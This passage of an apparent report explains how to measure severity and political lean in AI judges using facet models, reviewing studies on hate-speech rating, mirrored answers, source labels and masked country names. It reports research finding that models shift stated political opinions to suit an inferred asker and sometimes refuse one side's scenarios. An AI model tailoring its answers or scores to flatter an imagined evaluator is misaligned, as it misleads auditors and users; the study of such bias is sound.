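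The last requirement is that the scores fit the equation reasonably well. Two statistics summarise each judge's fit, using the same standardised residuals used to measure halo. Outfit is the unweighted average of the squared residuals. Infit is an average that gives more weight to scores that are harder to predict under the model. Both should be close to 1.

Infit and outfit differ most when a judge makes a single very unexpected decision. Suppose a judge gives 20 pass/fail verdicts, and 19 of them vary about as much as the model expects. In the other, the judge fails an answer that had a 0.95 probability of passing. The squared standardized residual for that verdict is 0.95² / (0.95 × 0.05) = 19, which raises outfit to 1.9. If each of the other verdicts has a variance of 0.2, infit is only about 1.2. High outfit with normal infit therefore suggests a few odd verdicts, while high infit suggests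 a judge that is erratic throughout.

By Linacre's rule of thumb, values from 0.5 to 1.5 are acceptable. A value well below 1 means the scores vary less than the model predicts. The Council of Europe chapter lists central tendency, halo, and raters copying each other among the usual causes.

Sunkavalli's judges had infit values from 0.11 to 0.78, so some were well outside Linacre's range. Sunkavalli attributes this to scores for the same essay moving together across criteria, which the facet model doesn't allow for. The study therefore uses the facet model only to describe the data and checks each conclusion about severity against plain averages. This approach seems right. A similar misfit will probably appear whenever one call produces several scores.

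### Disordered thresholds

A threshold is the point at which two neighbouring scores are equally likely. On a sound scale, the thresholds rise with the scores, so a 5 requires a better answer than a 4, and a 4 requires a better answer than a 3. If a higher threshold falls below a lower one, the thresholds are disordered.

On a three-point scale with thresholds at −1 and 1, if the answer, judge and item are all at 0, the probabilities of the three scores are 21%, 58% and 21%, so the answer usually gets the middle score. If the thresholds swap places, the probabilities become 42%, 16% and 42%. The middle score is now the least likely for this answer, and it isn't the most likely score at any level of answer quality, so in practice the judge is using a two-point scale.

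Disordered thresholds suggest a problem with the rating scale. They don't show that the software has failed, because the equation permits them, as the Council of Europe chapter points out. The usual remedy is to merge neighbouring scores and fit the model again.

A more detailed version of the model estimates separate thresholds for each item, each judge or each pairing of the two. It needs more data, roughly 30 ratings for each judge or item and 10 for each score. AI judges can easily produce that many, but if a judge almost never gives a 2, one threshold will still be poorly estimated.

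*When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings*, a conference paper from April 2026, studied raters whose severity depends on the score they are considering. It found that these differences in severity affected pass/fail decisions, and that ignoring them biased the estimates of overall severity.

### Interaction terms

The basic equation gives each judge a single severity for all items and all answers. An interaction term relaxes this by adding a correction for one combination, such as a particular judge on a particular item:

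log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = answer − item − judge − thresholdₖ − (judge × item)

A correction near 0 means the judge is about as severe on that item as its overall severity predicts, and a positive correction means it is harsher. A facet model would use these corrections to detect the judge that scores tone leniently and scores balance harshly.

Eckes tested the 54 pairings of 18 raters and three criteria in the German examination. The correction was at least twice its standard error in 18.5% of them, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. So even trained raters did not apply the same severity across criteria.

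The same method can test for differential rater functioning. Eckes replaced the criterion with the candidate's gender and found no rater whose severity differed reliably between men and women. Replacing gender with political side gives a measure of a judge's lean.

### Strict and flexible models

When a Rasch model fits the data badly, analysts in the Rasch tradition keep the model and treat the misfit as evidence of a fault in the items, the raters or the idea of what they measure. Most statisticians would look for a better model instead. Rasch analysts keep the model because it has a property called invariance. If the data fit, two judges can be compared regardless of which answers they scored, and two answers regardless of which judges scored them.

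Invariance requires every judge to respond equally sharply to differences in quality. More flexible models drop that requirement by giving each judge a slope that multiplies the difference between the answer's quality and the judge's severity. The steeper the slope, the more clearly the judge distinguishes good answers from bad ones. The table shows how likely a judge with a steep slope and one with a shallow slope are to pass an answer when both have a severity of 0.

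| Answer | Steep judge (slope 2) | Shallow judge (slope 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 logit | .12 | .38 |
| 0 logits | .50 | .50 |
| +1 logit | .88 | .62 |

The steep judge is harsher on the weak answer and more lenient on the strong one, so which judge is harsher depends on the answers they score. Defenders of the Rasch model want to avoid this dependence, but leaving slopes out of the model doesn't make real judges separate weak answers from strong ones equally sharply.

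Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, call the assumption of equal consistency potentially unrealistic and present one of the most flexible alternatives so far. Their model gives each rater a slope and a separate bias towards each person rated. The spread of those biases measures how consistent the rater's severity is. The model also lets a rating depend on the person rated just before, and lets a rater's sharpness change during a session. Those two features suit human raters, who can get tired or distracted. They matter less for an AI judge that scores every answer in a fresh call, but could matter for one that works through a long list in a single conversation.

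Slopes are harder to leave out, because a shallow slope naturally describes the score compression on some of Sunkavalli's essay tasks. The strict model seems better for designing a rubric, because the developer can still reword an item that misfits. A developer who must use a judge that nobody can retrain has more reason to choose a flexible model. Reporting results from both would show whether the choice changes the ranking of the judged models.

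### Nine models on a human hate-speech scale

Sachdeva and Boudol (August 2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied the strict approach to nine language models. They used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had labelled with a ten-item survey. The items range in severity from whether a comment is negative or disrespectful, to whether it insults or dehumanises a group, to whether it calls for violence or mass killing. Another item is whether the comment is hate speech. The corpus's makers had developed the survey with a facet model, so a tested human scale already existed.

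The nine models were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.1 and five open-weight models. Each model rated each comment once, answering all ten items in a single call. They rated a reference set of 70 comments, each with more than 200 human ratings, and a larger set of 5,990, each with at least four. In the larger set, Kimi K2.5 refused to rate 104 comments and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 44. The other seven refused none. A facet model can handle these gaps because it uses only the available scores.

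To compare the models with people, Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comment and item values at those from the human ratings and estimated only the models' severities and the thresholds. On this human-anchored scale, a model's severity is measured relative to human raters rather than other models.

A severe rater is one who seldom gives high scores. Because a higher score on this survey means a more hateful comment, a severe rater here is slow to call a comment hateful, and a content moderator would probably call the same person lenient. The labels would be reversed in the same way on a political rubric that scored answers for bias instead of balance.

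All nine models were less severe than the median human, which means they flagged comments more readily. GPT-5.4 was the closest to people, at −0.18 logits, so its odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring responses were 1.2 times those of a rater at 0. GPT-OSS 120B was at −0.76, so its odds were 2.1 times those of a rater at 0. Llama 3.3 70B was less severe still.

Sachdeva and Boudol also ran 33 models on the 70 reference comments. Severity correlated with a general index of capability at 0.52, so more capable models tended to be less ready to flag. They suggest several causes, including changes in training over time and better judgment of nuance, but a correlation across models can't show which of these is responsible.

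The models' severity also varied by item. Of the 90 interaction terms (ten items by nine models), 30 were statistically significant. Chance would produce about nine at the loosest threshold the study marks (*p* < 0.1), so most of the 30 are probably real. All nine models were more likely to call a comment "hate speech" than their overall severity predicted. They were generally less likely to say that a comment dehumanised a group, called for violence or called for mass killing.

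For example, 65% of the human raters but only 22% of the models rated a comment that insulted an immigrant with swear words and told them to learn the language as dehumanising. Another comment was about violent acts against disabled people. About 88% of both humans and models rated it as violent, but 75% of the humans and only 11% of the models rated it as calling for mass killing. Sachdeva and Boudol conclude that the models take the extreme items more literally than people do, but apply the general label "hate speech" more broadly. They suspect that safety training causes the broad labelling, but did not test this.

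No single correction for severity could fix both tendencies. Making a model less likely to flag content would bring its answers on hate speech closer to the human level but move its answers on mass killing further away. A political rubric with one broad item ("is the answer biased?") and several specific ones ("does it leave out the main opposing argument?") could have the same problem.

Sachdeva and Boudol then reversed the order of the survey questions, putting the item on mass killing first. Most models' odds of choosing the more hateful response fell. The change was significant for the four least capable models by the index, with odds ratios from 1.31 for MiniMax M2.5 to 1.84 for GPT-OSS 120B. A ratio of 1.84 means those odds fell to 54% of what they had been.

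That is a shift of 0.61 logits. GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS 120B were 0.58 logits apart in the original order, so reversing the survey moved one model by about as much as the difference between those two. Asking each item in a separate call would remove the order. When Sachdeva and Boudol tried this, most models moved by less than 0.2 logits, but MiniMax M2.5 shifted 0.63 logits toward flagging.

The models' severity also changed with the group that a comment targeted, which is a form of differential rater functioning.

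A further analysis used the nine models' ratings of the larger set without any human anchoring. The thresholds between rating categories were in order for four items, including sentiment and respect, and slightly disordered for insults and for claims about a group's status. For dehumanisation, violence and mass killing they followed no general order, so a step from "disagree" to "neither" did not reliably mark a lower level than a step from "agree" to "strongly agree".

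Agreement figures gave little sign of this. The models agreed with one another more closely than people did on nine of the ten items. On the violence item, for example, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.758 for the models and 0.697 for the human raters. The agreement figures come from the 70 reference comments and the thresholds from the larger set, so the two are not exactly comparable. Still, raters can agree well on a disordered scale if they all jump from one end to the other on the same comments.

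The disorder is partly due to the survey itself. Its designers had already merged the five responses on these three items into two for human raters, because people did not use all five in order either. Whether a comment calls for mass killing is close to a yes-or-no question, so five levels of agreement add little. Many viewpoint checks are similar. An answer either mentions tenants' fear of eviction or it doesn't, and scoring that from 1 to 5 would likely produce the same disorder.

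### Separate models for human and AI raters

Sachdeva and Boudol placed AI raters on a human scale. In their October 2026 study of news summaries, Cong and colleagues instead fitted one facet model to the eight human raters and another to the 17 AI judges. This avoids forcing the two groups to share a scale, but each scale has its own origin, so the study can only compare the groups' patterns. It can't show whether the AI judges were harsher than the people.

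Besides the rankings of the summaries, the study compares which cases each group found hard to judge. For each summary and criterion, Cong and colleagues measured the average distance between the ratings and the facet model's predictions, which they call residual hardness. It is large where raters disagree in ways that neither quality nor severity explains.

How hard a summary was for people had a rank correlation of only 0.09 with how hard it was for the AI judges. The correlation was also 0.09 between the experts and the larger models, even though those two groups ranked the summaries fairly similarly. People and AI judges differed most on consistency with the source article and on coherence. With each group's median as the cutoff between easy and hard, 75% of the summaries were hard for the AI judges on consistency, compared with 51% for people. On coherence, 35% were hard for the AI judges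 and 57% for people.

Three limitations weaken this finding. An average gap based on eight people is noisy, and noise lowers any correlation. Hardness may also measure different things in the two groups, because it followed disagreement between raters much more closely among people than among AI judges. The largest of the 17 judges had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Still, the contrast between consistency and coherence remained under several changes of method, including fitting a single model to everyone's ratings.

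The study provides no evidence about disordered thresholds because its software forced the thresholds to be in order. A developer who wants to check for disorder needs software that lets thresholds fall in any order.

Developers often send people the cases on which AI judges disagree most for spot checks. If people and AI judges find different cases hard, that selection will miss many answers that people would argue about.

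### Does a human scale mean the same thing to an AI judge?

The main objection to this approach is that a scale tested on people may measure something else when a language model uses it. *Position*, a 2025 paper that argues against giving human tests to AI, states that a comparison between two populations is valid only if the test items measure the same thing in both, a property called measurement invariance. Without this property, the paper argues, either the test is flawed or the trait works differently in the two populations, if language models have it at all.

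The clearest failure comes from personality tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which Dorner and colleagues gave three language models a standard human questionnaire. The models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, and their answers did not group into the five traits the questionnaire measures in people. Yet a common measure of internal consistency looked acceptable, so a researcher who checked only that would have missed both problems.

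But those models were describing themselves, while an AI judge describes a text that other raters can also read. A model may be able to recognise an insult even if it has no stable level of extraversion to report. Failure on a personality test is therefore weak evidence that judging scales don't carry over.

The evidence on judging is mixed. When Sachdeva and Boudol built a scale from the nine models' ratings alone, it ranked the 5,990 comments almost as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The positions of the survey items matched less closely. Items on respect, attacks and insults were spaced about as they were for people, but those on dehumanisation, violence and mass killing were much further apart. Relative to the other items, "hate speech" became easier to endorse and "dehumanises" became harder. Sachdeva and Boudol conclude that a survey validated for human raters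 may not be valid for AI raters.

A human-anchored severity is still meaningful, but it averages over items that the judge may interpret differently from human raters. The interaction terms show where that happens, so a developer should publish them along with the overall severity. An item with a large interaction needs rewording or separate treatment before its scores count towards a total.

The 0.92 should not reassure anyone who grades political answers. It comes from pooling nine models and ten items, and a single judge would probably do worse. The comments also ranged from support for a group to calls for mass killing, which makes them easier to rank correctly than two polished answers about rent caps, which are much closer together.

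Political answers also raise the question of whether the scale is invariant across human raters. Sachdeva and Boudol could use an existing scale that thousands of human raters had helped to build. Before anchoring an AI judge to human ratings of balance, a developer would need to fit the facet model separately to raters from the left and from the right, and check that "gives the other side's best argument" is an equally hard item for both. If the item is harder for one group, there are two human scales, and the AI judge's severity depends on which one the developer chooses.

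## Ideological bias as severity that depends on the side taken

An interaction term can show that a judge is harsh on one item and lenient on another. With the answer's political side in place of the item, the same kind of term measures the judge's lean:

log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = answer − item − judge − thresholdₖ − (judge × side)

The last term is the extra severity that a judge applies to one side's answers. If it is 0.3 logits for the right and −0.3 for the left, the judge leans left by 0.6 logits. The odds that the judge gives the higher rather than the lower of two neighbouring scores are then 1.8 times as high for a left answer as for a right answer of equal quality.

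When the answers from both sides are equally good, a judge's lean in points is its average score for one side minus its average for the other. The table shows three new invented judges scoring such answers.

| Judge | Left answers | Right answers | Average | Severity relative to the panel | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 lenient | none |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 harsh | none |
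| C | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | none | 1 point to the left |

The panel's average score is 3.5, the same as Judge C's. A developer who checked only severity would correct or drop Judges A and B and keep Judge C, the only one with an ideological lean. Raising or lowering all of a judge's scores by half a point corrects A and B, but shifting all of C's scores by a constant would not remove its lean.

The calculation works only because the answers are known to be equally good. Without that knowledge, the developer has only the panel's averages, which are 3.67 for the left and 3.33 for the right. A facet model would treat that third of a point as a real difference in quality. Judge C's lean would then appear to be only two-thirds of a point, and Judges A and B would each appear to lean right by a third. Measuring a lean therefore requires evidence about the answers' quality that doesn't come from the judges.

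Score compression can also look like a lean. Suppose the right's answers deserve a 4 and the left's a 2, and a judge halves every answer's distance from 3. It gives the right 3.5, which is half a point too low, and the left 2.5, which is half a point too high. If the left's answers had been better, the same judge would have favoured the right. A tester can distinguish compression from a lean by including good and bad answers from both sides.

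### Gaps in grades and gaps in quality

Researchers who study human grading have the same difficulty with quality. People in the United States often complain that left-wing professors mark conservative students down. Al-Gharbi (2019) described a study of more than 7,200 undergraduates in which liberal and conservative students' grades differed by less than a tenth of a point on a 4-point scale. Al-Gharbi thought this gap too small to change many final letter grades. Pacific Standard's *No, Professors Aren’t Discriminating Against Conservative Students* covers a working paper, probably the same research, led by Matthew Woessner, a public policy professor and self-described lifelong Republican. It concludes that the evidence for bias is minimal at best.

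These results are close to null, but a gap in grades does not by itself measure bias. Equal grades would conceal a bias against conservative students if their work was slightly better, and a small gap would be fair if their work was slightly worse. Overall grades also include subjects such as chemistry, where a professor may never learn a student's politics.

Comparing graders with each other removes part of this problem. *Partisan Grading* (Bar and Zussman, 2012) used voter registration records to identify Republican and Democratic professors at an elite American university. Republican professors gave less equal grades than their Democratic colleagues, and gave Black students lower grades relative to white students. If the two groups of professors taught similar students, differences in the students' work can't explain this, but students choose their courses, so the two groups may have taught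 different kinds of students. The comparison also can't show which professors' grades were closer to what the students deserved, just as a panel's scores can't show which judge is right.

In *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*, Quinn (2022) held quality constant by having teachers grade identical second-grade writing samples, presented as the work of either a Black or a white student. On a general grade-level scale, teachers were 4.7 percentage points more likely to rate the sample at or above grade level when they believed a white student had written it. When teachers used a rubric with specific criteria, the gap almost disappeared.

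Quinn's figure is weak evidence of how large a political lean would be, because it concerns race rather than political side, and the pupils' essays weren't arguments about race. The finding about rubrics is more useful. A judge has less room for preference when asked "Does the answer explain why caps might discourage building?" than when asked "Is the answer balanced?", although whoever writes the specific questions then decides which arguments count.

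### Stated opinions

Quinn's results suggest that asking a judge for its opinions may not reveal its bias, though it takes much less work than an experiment. Teachers' measured racial attitudes, implicit or explicit, had no detectable connection with the gap in their grades.

*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar null result for AI. In the study, 26 models answered three political questionnaires ten times each, then labelled news articles by political slant. The models' positions on the questionnaires were stable, and nearly all fell in the libertarian-left quarter of the Political Compass, a widely used online quiz. A model's economic position had a correlation of only 0.065 with its labelling errors on economic news, but the models' opinions were so similar that a connection would have been hard to detect.

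The opinions that models express also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) put survey questions to six models and compared their answers with those of American voters. On 500 strongly partisan questions, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70% to 77% of the time. The share fell to between 14% and 43% when the prompt began "As a conservative Republican", and rose to between 85% and 93% when the opening identified the asker as a progressive Democrat.

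Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. When the prompt didn't identify the asker, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time. The left-leaning opinions in ordinary audits may therefore come partly from models adjusting their answers to suit an imagined researcher.

To test for a halo from stance, the tester asks the judge which policy it prefers, but the judge may adapt its answer to the asker. The tester should therefore ask once without stating an identity, once as a conservative and once as a progressive, and treat the preference as known only if it stays the same. The tester should take the same care with the grading prompt, because the judge might adapt its scores too.

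Models can also behave differently when judging answers to a question than when answering it themselves. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on divisive questions, including moral dilemmas and political controversies. When asked directly, the models often said that a question was debatable. They were generally much less neutral when they had to judge two answers that took opposite sides.

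### Mirrored answers

Radharapu and colleagues used mirrored answers, which are pairs that argue opposite sides but are otherwise as alike as possible. To measure a lean this way, a tester matches the two answers in structure, length, tone and number of factual claims. The judge scores each answer in a separate call. The tester subtracts the right-leaning answer's score from the left-leaning answer's score, repeats this on many topics and averages the differences. A positive average suggests that the judge leans left.

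In Radharapu and colleagues' version, a second copy of the judge wrote both answers, each up to 100 words long, and a third checked that neither conceded to the other side. The judge either scored each answer from 0 to 10 or compared the pair, with the option of declaring a tie. Neutrality was the share of pairs with equal scores or a tie.

On controversial questions, the models were less neutral as judges, in both formats, than when they answered directly. Neutrality fell most when the judge saw the two answers together. When it scored them separately, it often gave both sides the same score if both were well argued. After reading the transcripts, Radharapu and colleagues concluded that the judges' scores depended more on reasoning and presentation than on stance.

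A low share of ties is weak evidence of a lean. A judge that preferred the left's answer on half the topics and the right's on the other half would never declare a tie, yet its average lean would be zero. Random variation also breaks ties on an 11-point scale. And a model may write better arguments for the side it favours, and the judge could then be correct to score them higher. The experiment shows that AI judges pick winners on contested questions, but not that they pick the side they agree with. The models are also old now, the strongest being GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

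Radharapu and colleagues tried to remove argument quality as a factor by having GPT-4o score one-word answers such as "yes" and "no". It gave both very low scores, and many pairs tied, but only because there was almost nothing to grade. Having several writers, including people from each side, produce the pairs is a better remedy. If the left's answers score higher whoever wrote them, writing quality is a less likely explanation.

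The tester should also report the lean by topic. On American political questions, Radharapu and colleagues' judges often relied on constitutional precedent, including on citizenship for children born in the country to undocumented immigrants and on removing "In God We Trust" from the currency. Precedent probably helps the left on citizenship and the right on the motto, so a single left-right average could hide both effects.

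### Source labels, swapped or hidden

A simpler design keeps the text the same and changes only the label describing its author. The tester scores each answer once with no label and once with each label, such as "written by a conservative". Since the text is identical, a score difference larger than the usual variation between runs must come from the label.

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models rate a statement differently depending on who is said to have written it. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 statements on each of 24 contested topics, 4,800 in all. The same four models rated their agreement with every statement, from 0% to 100%, under ten conditions. One condition gave no source. The others attributed the statement to a person, to a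 person from China, France or the United States, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models by name.

Average agreement was generally above 90% when no source was given. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered agreement for all four models. The drop was largest for the Chinese model, DeepSeek Reasoner, at 6 percentage points over all topics. On international politics, DeepSeek's agreement fell by 24 points, Grok 2's by 14 and o3-mini's by 3. Mistral's fell by 5, which was not statistically significant.

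The models' stated reasons suggest that they were checking whether the opinion suited the author. DeepSeek scored a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China", reasoning that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Grok 2 scored a case for universal public healthcare 95% from "a person" and 0% from "a person from the USA". Germani and Spitale think that the models infer what someone from the stated country would believe and then evaluate the statement from that viewpoint. In a political test, such a model might mark down a conservative's case for rent caps and a progressive's case against them, so the tester should try both expected and unexpected pairings of author and opinion.

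Many labels had little or no effect. Chinese authors received no visible penalty on environmental topics. DeepSeek penalized them strongly on media freedom, but not on health misinformation or social media regulation. On the war in Gaza, it agreed about one point more with Chinese authors. A test on one or two topics could therefore miss the effect or greatly exaggerate it.

Germani and Spitale asked the models to rate agreement rather than quality, and a judge with a rubric might react less to labels. Their design can't detect a lean that comes from the text itself, because the text never changes. They interpret the high agreement without labels as evidence against sharp ideological differences between the models. But the four models were rating statements they had written themselves, so a lean they all shared would also have produced high agreement.

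Developers can avoid the effect of labels by removing them, including the names of AI systems, since judges may treat an answer differently when they recognise a well-known name. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested this bias and several others, and found that models were more robust to them when they reasoned before giving a verdict.

Hiding identities is harder when they are part of the answer. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) asked seven open-weight models to analyse invented violations of international law, such as the recruitment of child soldiers. Each scenario had two versions, identical except that the aggressor and the victim were swapped. Claude Opus 4.5 then compared the two analyses, scored their inconsistency from 0 to 15, and named the country that any inconsistency favoured.

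All seven models were less consistent when the countries were in conflict or political tension than when they were fictional or had no serious dispute. The difference ranged from 0.5 points for Gemma 4 31B to 2.1 for Qwen3.5 122B. An AI judge gave these scores and might itself have favored some countries, so Abboud and colleagues had it rescore 1,050 pairs of analyses with the countries disguised as "Country X" and "Country Y".

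Total scores fell by only 0.25 points out of 15 for the countries in conflict or tension and by 0.05 for the fictional ones, so knowing the real countries accounted for about 0.2 points. The ranking of the seven models stayed the same.

The direction of the inconsistencies was less stable. For 11 of 24 countries (three are shown in the table), the share of pairs in which the judge named the country as favoured moved towards an even split. Ukraine's share changed less.

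| Country | Share favouring it, names visible | Share favouring it, names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 78% | 50% |
| United States | 79% | 54% |
| South Korea | 84% | 65% |
| Ukraine | 82% | 72% |

Abboud and colleagues can't tell whether the judge relied on prior opinions or on relevant knowledge that the disguise removed. The shares also come from few pairs. A developer who looked only at the totals would still have concluded that the countries' identities hardly mattered, because a lean depends on which side benefits, and the totals measure only how much two analyses differ.

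Identities were also hard to hide in the experiment. When only the country names were replaced, a second judge, GLM-4.7, still identified both countries in 45% of the pairs about active conflicts. Removing capitals, leaders and other clues reduced that to 10%. GLM-4.7 also preferred one of the two placeholder labels, so Abboud and colleagues could not use its verdicts on which disguised country was favored. In a political test, the tester should swap the placeholders between the sides. Masking can test for reactions to names and parties but not to positions, because hiding which side an argument about rent caps takes would mean hiding the argument itself.

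### Answers of known slant

Another approach is to give the judge texts whose slant others have already rated and check whether its errors are equally large for left-leaning and right-leaning texts. Sakhawat and colleagues did this with about 1,000 news articles from late 2025. Each of the 26 models read the headline and opening paragraph and chose one of seven labels, from far left (−3) through centre (0) to far right (+3). The reference labels came from Ground News, a site that combines media monitors' ratings.

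On average, the models placed articles 0.26 points too far left. They labelled 19% of the far-left articles correctly, but about 2% of the far-right ones. The average error was 1.30 points on far-left articles and 1.88 on far-right ones. Errors at either end of the scale can only go towards the other end, so the average label was −1.70 for far-left articles and +1.12 for far-right ones.

A model that classes too many texts as left-wing can favour the right in its scores, depending on the rubric. If the rubric takes points off for slant, a judge with these errors would rate the far-left text as more slanted than the far-right one and mark it down more. It would also take points off a neutral answer that it mistook for a left-wing one.

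The reference labels are also uncertain because they rely on ratings of news outlets rather than of individual articles. A far-right site can publish an ordinary report about a storm, and a model that correctly labelled that report as centrist would be marked wrong. If far-right outlets published more such reports than far-left ones, that alone could explain some of the asymmetry.

A tester who uses AI judges to decide which side an answer takes faces a similar problem. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three AI judges classified answers from ten models as for a position, against it or neutral. Two judges agreed on 61% to 72% of about 22,900 answers, depending on the pair.

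Wrong side labels usually make a lean look smaller. If *L* and *R* are a judge's average scores for the left and the right, and a share *e* of each side's answers carries the other side's label, the apparent averages are

(1 − *e*)*L* + *eR* for the left, and (1 − *e*)*R* + *eL* for the right.

The difference between them is (1 − 2*e*)(*L* − *R*), assuming that both sides have equal numbers of answers and that labelling errors are unrelated to the scores. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, a one-point lean appears as 0.6 points. Testers can avoid most of this problem by commissioning answers for a stated side, because they then know which side each answer was meant to support.

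### An interaction term for each group

If the tester fixes each answer's quality at a trusted score and labels the side it takes, the interaction term gives every judge's lean at once. This approach doesn't need matched pairs, so it can use ordinary answers of varying quality.

Sachdeva and Boudol estimated such corrections in their hate-speech study, using the group a comment targeted instead of political side. They included only comments where at least 75% of the human raters agreed on a single target. The 14 groups were defined by gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexuality. Across the 126 combinations of group and model (nine models in all), 82 corrections were statistically significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance at the study's loosest threshold.

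| Group targeted | Models' readiness to flag, compared with their overall severity |
|---|---|
| Muslims | All nine flagged more readily |
| Jewish people | Most flagged more readily |
| Gay people | Most flagged less readily |
| Black people | More capable models generally flagged less readily, and less capable ones all flagged more readily |

Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 had the most significant corrections. Giving each model a single severity score would have hidden all these differences, and a content moderator who relied on that score would have protected some groups more than others.

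With thousands of comments and ten items for each, even a small correction can be statistically significant. The result also depends on the human ratings that fixed the comments' scores. If human raters were slow to recognise hatred of Muslims, a model that judged every group by the same standard would seem oversensitive to it. This is a real possibility, because earlier research by Sachdeva and others found that people rate comments differently when the target is a group they belong to.

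The human ratings did at least show that all nine models readily flagged comments about Muslims. If the scale had been built from the models' own ratings, most of this shared tendency would have been mistaken for hatefulness in the comments.

Refusals should be counted separately, because a judge that refuses to score the right's most provocative answers may show little bias on the rest. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, addressed a similar problem in models' own political answers with a two-stage model that first estimates how likely a model is to avoid a question, then estimates the political position of the answers it gives. They found that standard models often avoided taking a position rather than showing a bias, though they tested only two small or old ones. A newer model, Qwen3.5 122B, did refuse one-sidedly in Abboud and colleagues' study,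 rejecting a scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22% of the pairs involving conflict or tension.

### An error that one side makes more often

The definition of lean has to account for differences in accuracy between answers. Suppose a judge scores ten left-wing answers that support rent caps and ten right-wing answers that oppose them. Six of the left-wing answers and two of the right-wing ones misstate the number of rent-capped flats, which anyone can check in the city's register. The answers are otherwise equally good, and the rubric takes off a point for a factual error. The table shows the scores from three invented judges.

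| Judge | Left, correct | Left, with error | Right, correct | Right, with error | Left average | Right average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| E | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| F | 3.5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.2 | 3.8 |

Judge D has no lean, although its average score for the left is 0.4 points lower. It gives correct answers a 4 and incorrect ones a 3 on both sides, so the gap exists only because more of the left's answers are incorrect. Judges E and F both lean right. Judge E takes off two points for the left's errors and one for the right's. Judge F takes half a point off the left's correct answers, as if being on that side were evidence of a mistake.

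A developer who required equal averages for both sides would reject Judge D. A judge could meet that requirement only by overlooking some of the left's errors, which would bias it toward the left. Such a judge would also be a poor test of truth-seeking, the other principle in the federal rules on AI procurement.

A judge can be biased toward one side without preferring it. If its training data contained more fact-checks of the left than of the right, it might catch 90% of the left's errors but only 50% of the right's. By the definition used here, that is a bias toward the right, because equally accurate answers get different scores. Evaluators can test for this by inserting the same false figure into answers from both sides and comparing the deductions. Where the sides tend to make different mistakes, someone has to decide which ones are equally serious.

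The rubric can also favour a side even when the judge doesn't. If eight of the ten facts on a checklist are ones that the left often gets wrong, even Judge D will give the left lower scores. Replacing the judge won't help, and the interaction term won't reveal the problem, because every judge who follows the checklist will produce the same gap. The remedy is to have people from both sides review the checklist.

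The definition is least useful when the two sides disagree about whether a claim is an error. If an answer states that rent caps always reduce building, one expert might call that false because of "always", while another might accept it as a fair summary. Training a judge on facts doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Germani and Spitale describe earlier research in which some reward models, which score answers while another model is in training, still favoured left-leaning content after training on statements verified as true. When a claim is disputed, the two sides have different standards for whether two answers are equally good, and the same judge may lean left by one and right by the other. The tester can calculate the lean under both standards, or leave the claim out of the accuracy score.

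## When all the judges lean the same way

With mirrored answers or trusted scores, a tester knows how good each side's answers are before any judge reads them. A developer who has neither will often compare AI judges and publish how often they agree, but that check can't detect a lean that all the judges share.

### Why the scores hide a shared lean

The argument uses the facet model with an interaction term for political side. The item, the thresholds and each judge's general severity stay fixed.

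1. The model predicts a score from the answer's quality minus, among other things, the extra severity that the judge applies to that answer's side.
2. Suppose every judge is 0.6 logits more generous to the left than the tester believes. Each judge's extra severity towards left answers is then 0.6 lower.
3. Suppose also that every left answer is 0.6 logits worse than the tester believes.
4. The two changes cancel out, because (answer − 0.6) − (judge × side − 0.6) = answer − (judge × side). Every judge's odds of giving any score to any answer stay exactly the same.
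5. Agreement, kappa, correlation and the fit statistics all come from the scores, so they stay the same too.

The same scores could therefore come either from fair judges grading better answers from the left, or from left-leaning judges grading equally good answers from both sides. Adding judges or answers doesn't help if the second step applies to every judge and the third step applies to every answer from the left.

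In this invented example, every judge on the panel gives the left's answers a 4 and the right's a 3. Each row of the table gives a possible explanation for those scores.

| What the left's answers deserve | What the right's answers deserve | Lean that every judge must have |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 2.5 | 1 point to the right |
| 4 | 3 | none |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 1 point to the left |
| 3 | 4 | 2 points to the left |

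The judges agree perfectly in all four cases, with a kappa of 1. If a new judge gives both sides 3.5, the tester learns that it leans one point further right than the others. But the tester can use the scores only to compare the judges' leans, not to determine which judges, if any, are neutral.

Agreement could still be evidence of neutrality if the judges' leans were independent, each as likely to go left as right. Twenty such judges would rarely all lean left by the same amount, so close agreement would suggest that every lean was small. AI judges don't meet this condition well. Their developers train them on overlapping text, and nearly all of the 26 models that Sakhawat and colleagues tested fell in the same quarter of the Political Compass. A model's stated opinions are a poor guide to how it grades answers, but such similar opinions make it hard to assume that the judges' leans are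 independent. A developer who cites agreement as evidence of neutrality needs a reason to think that the judges would not all err in the same direction.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

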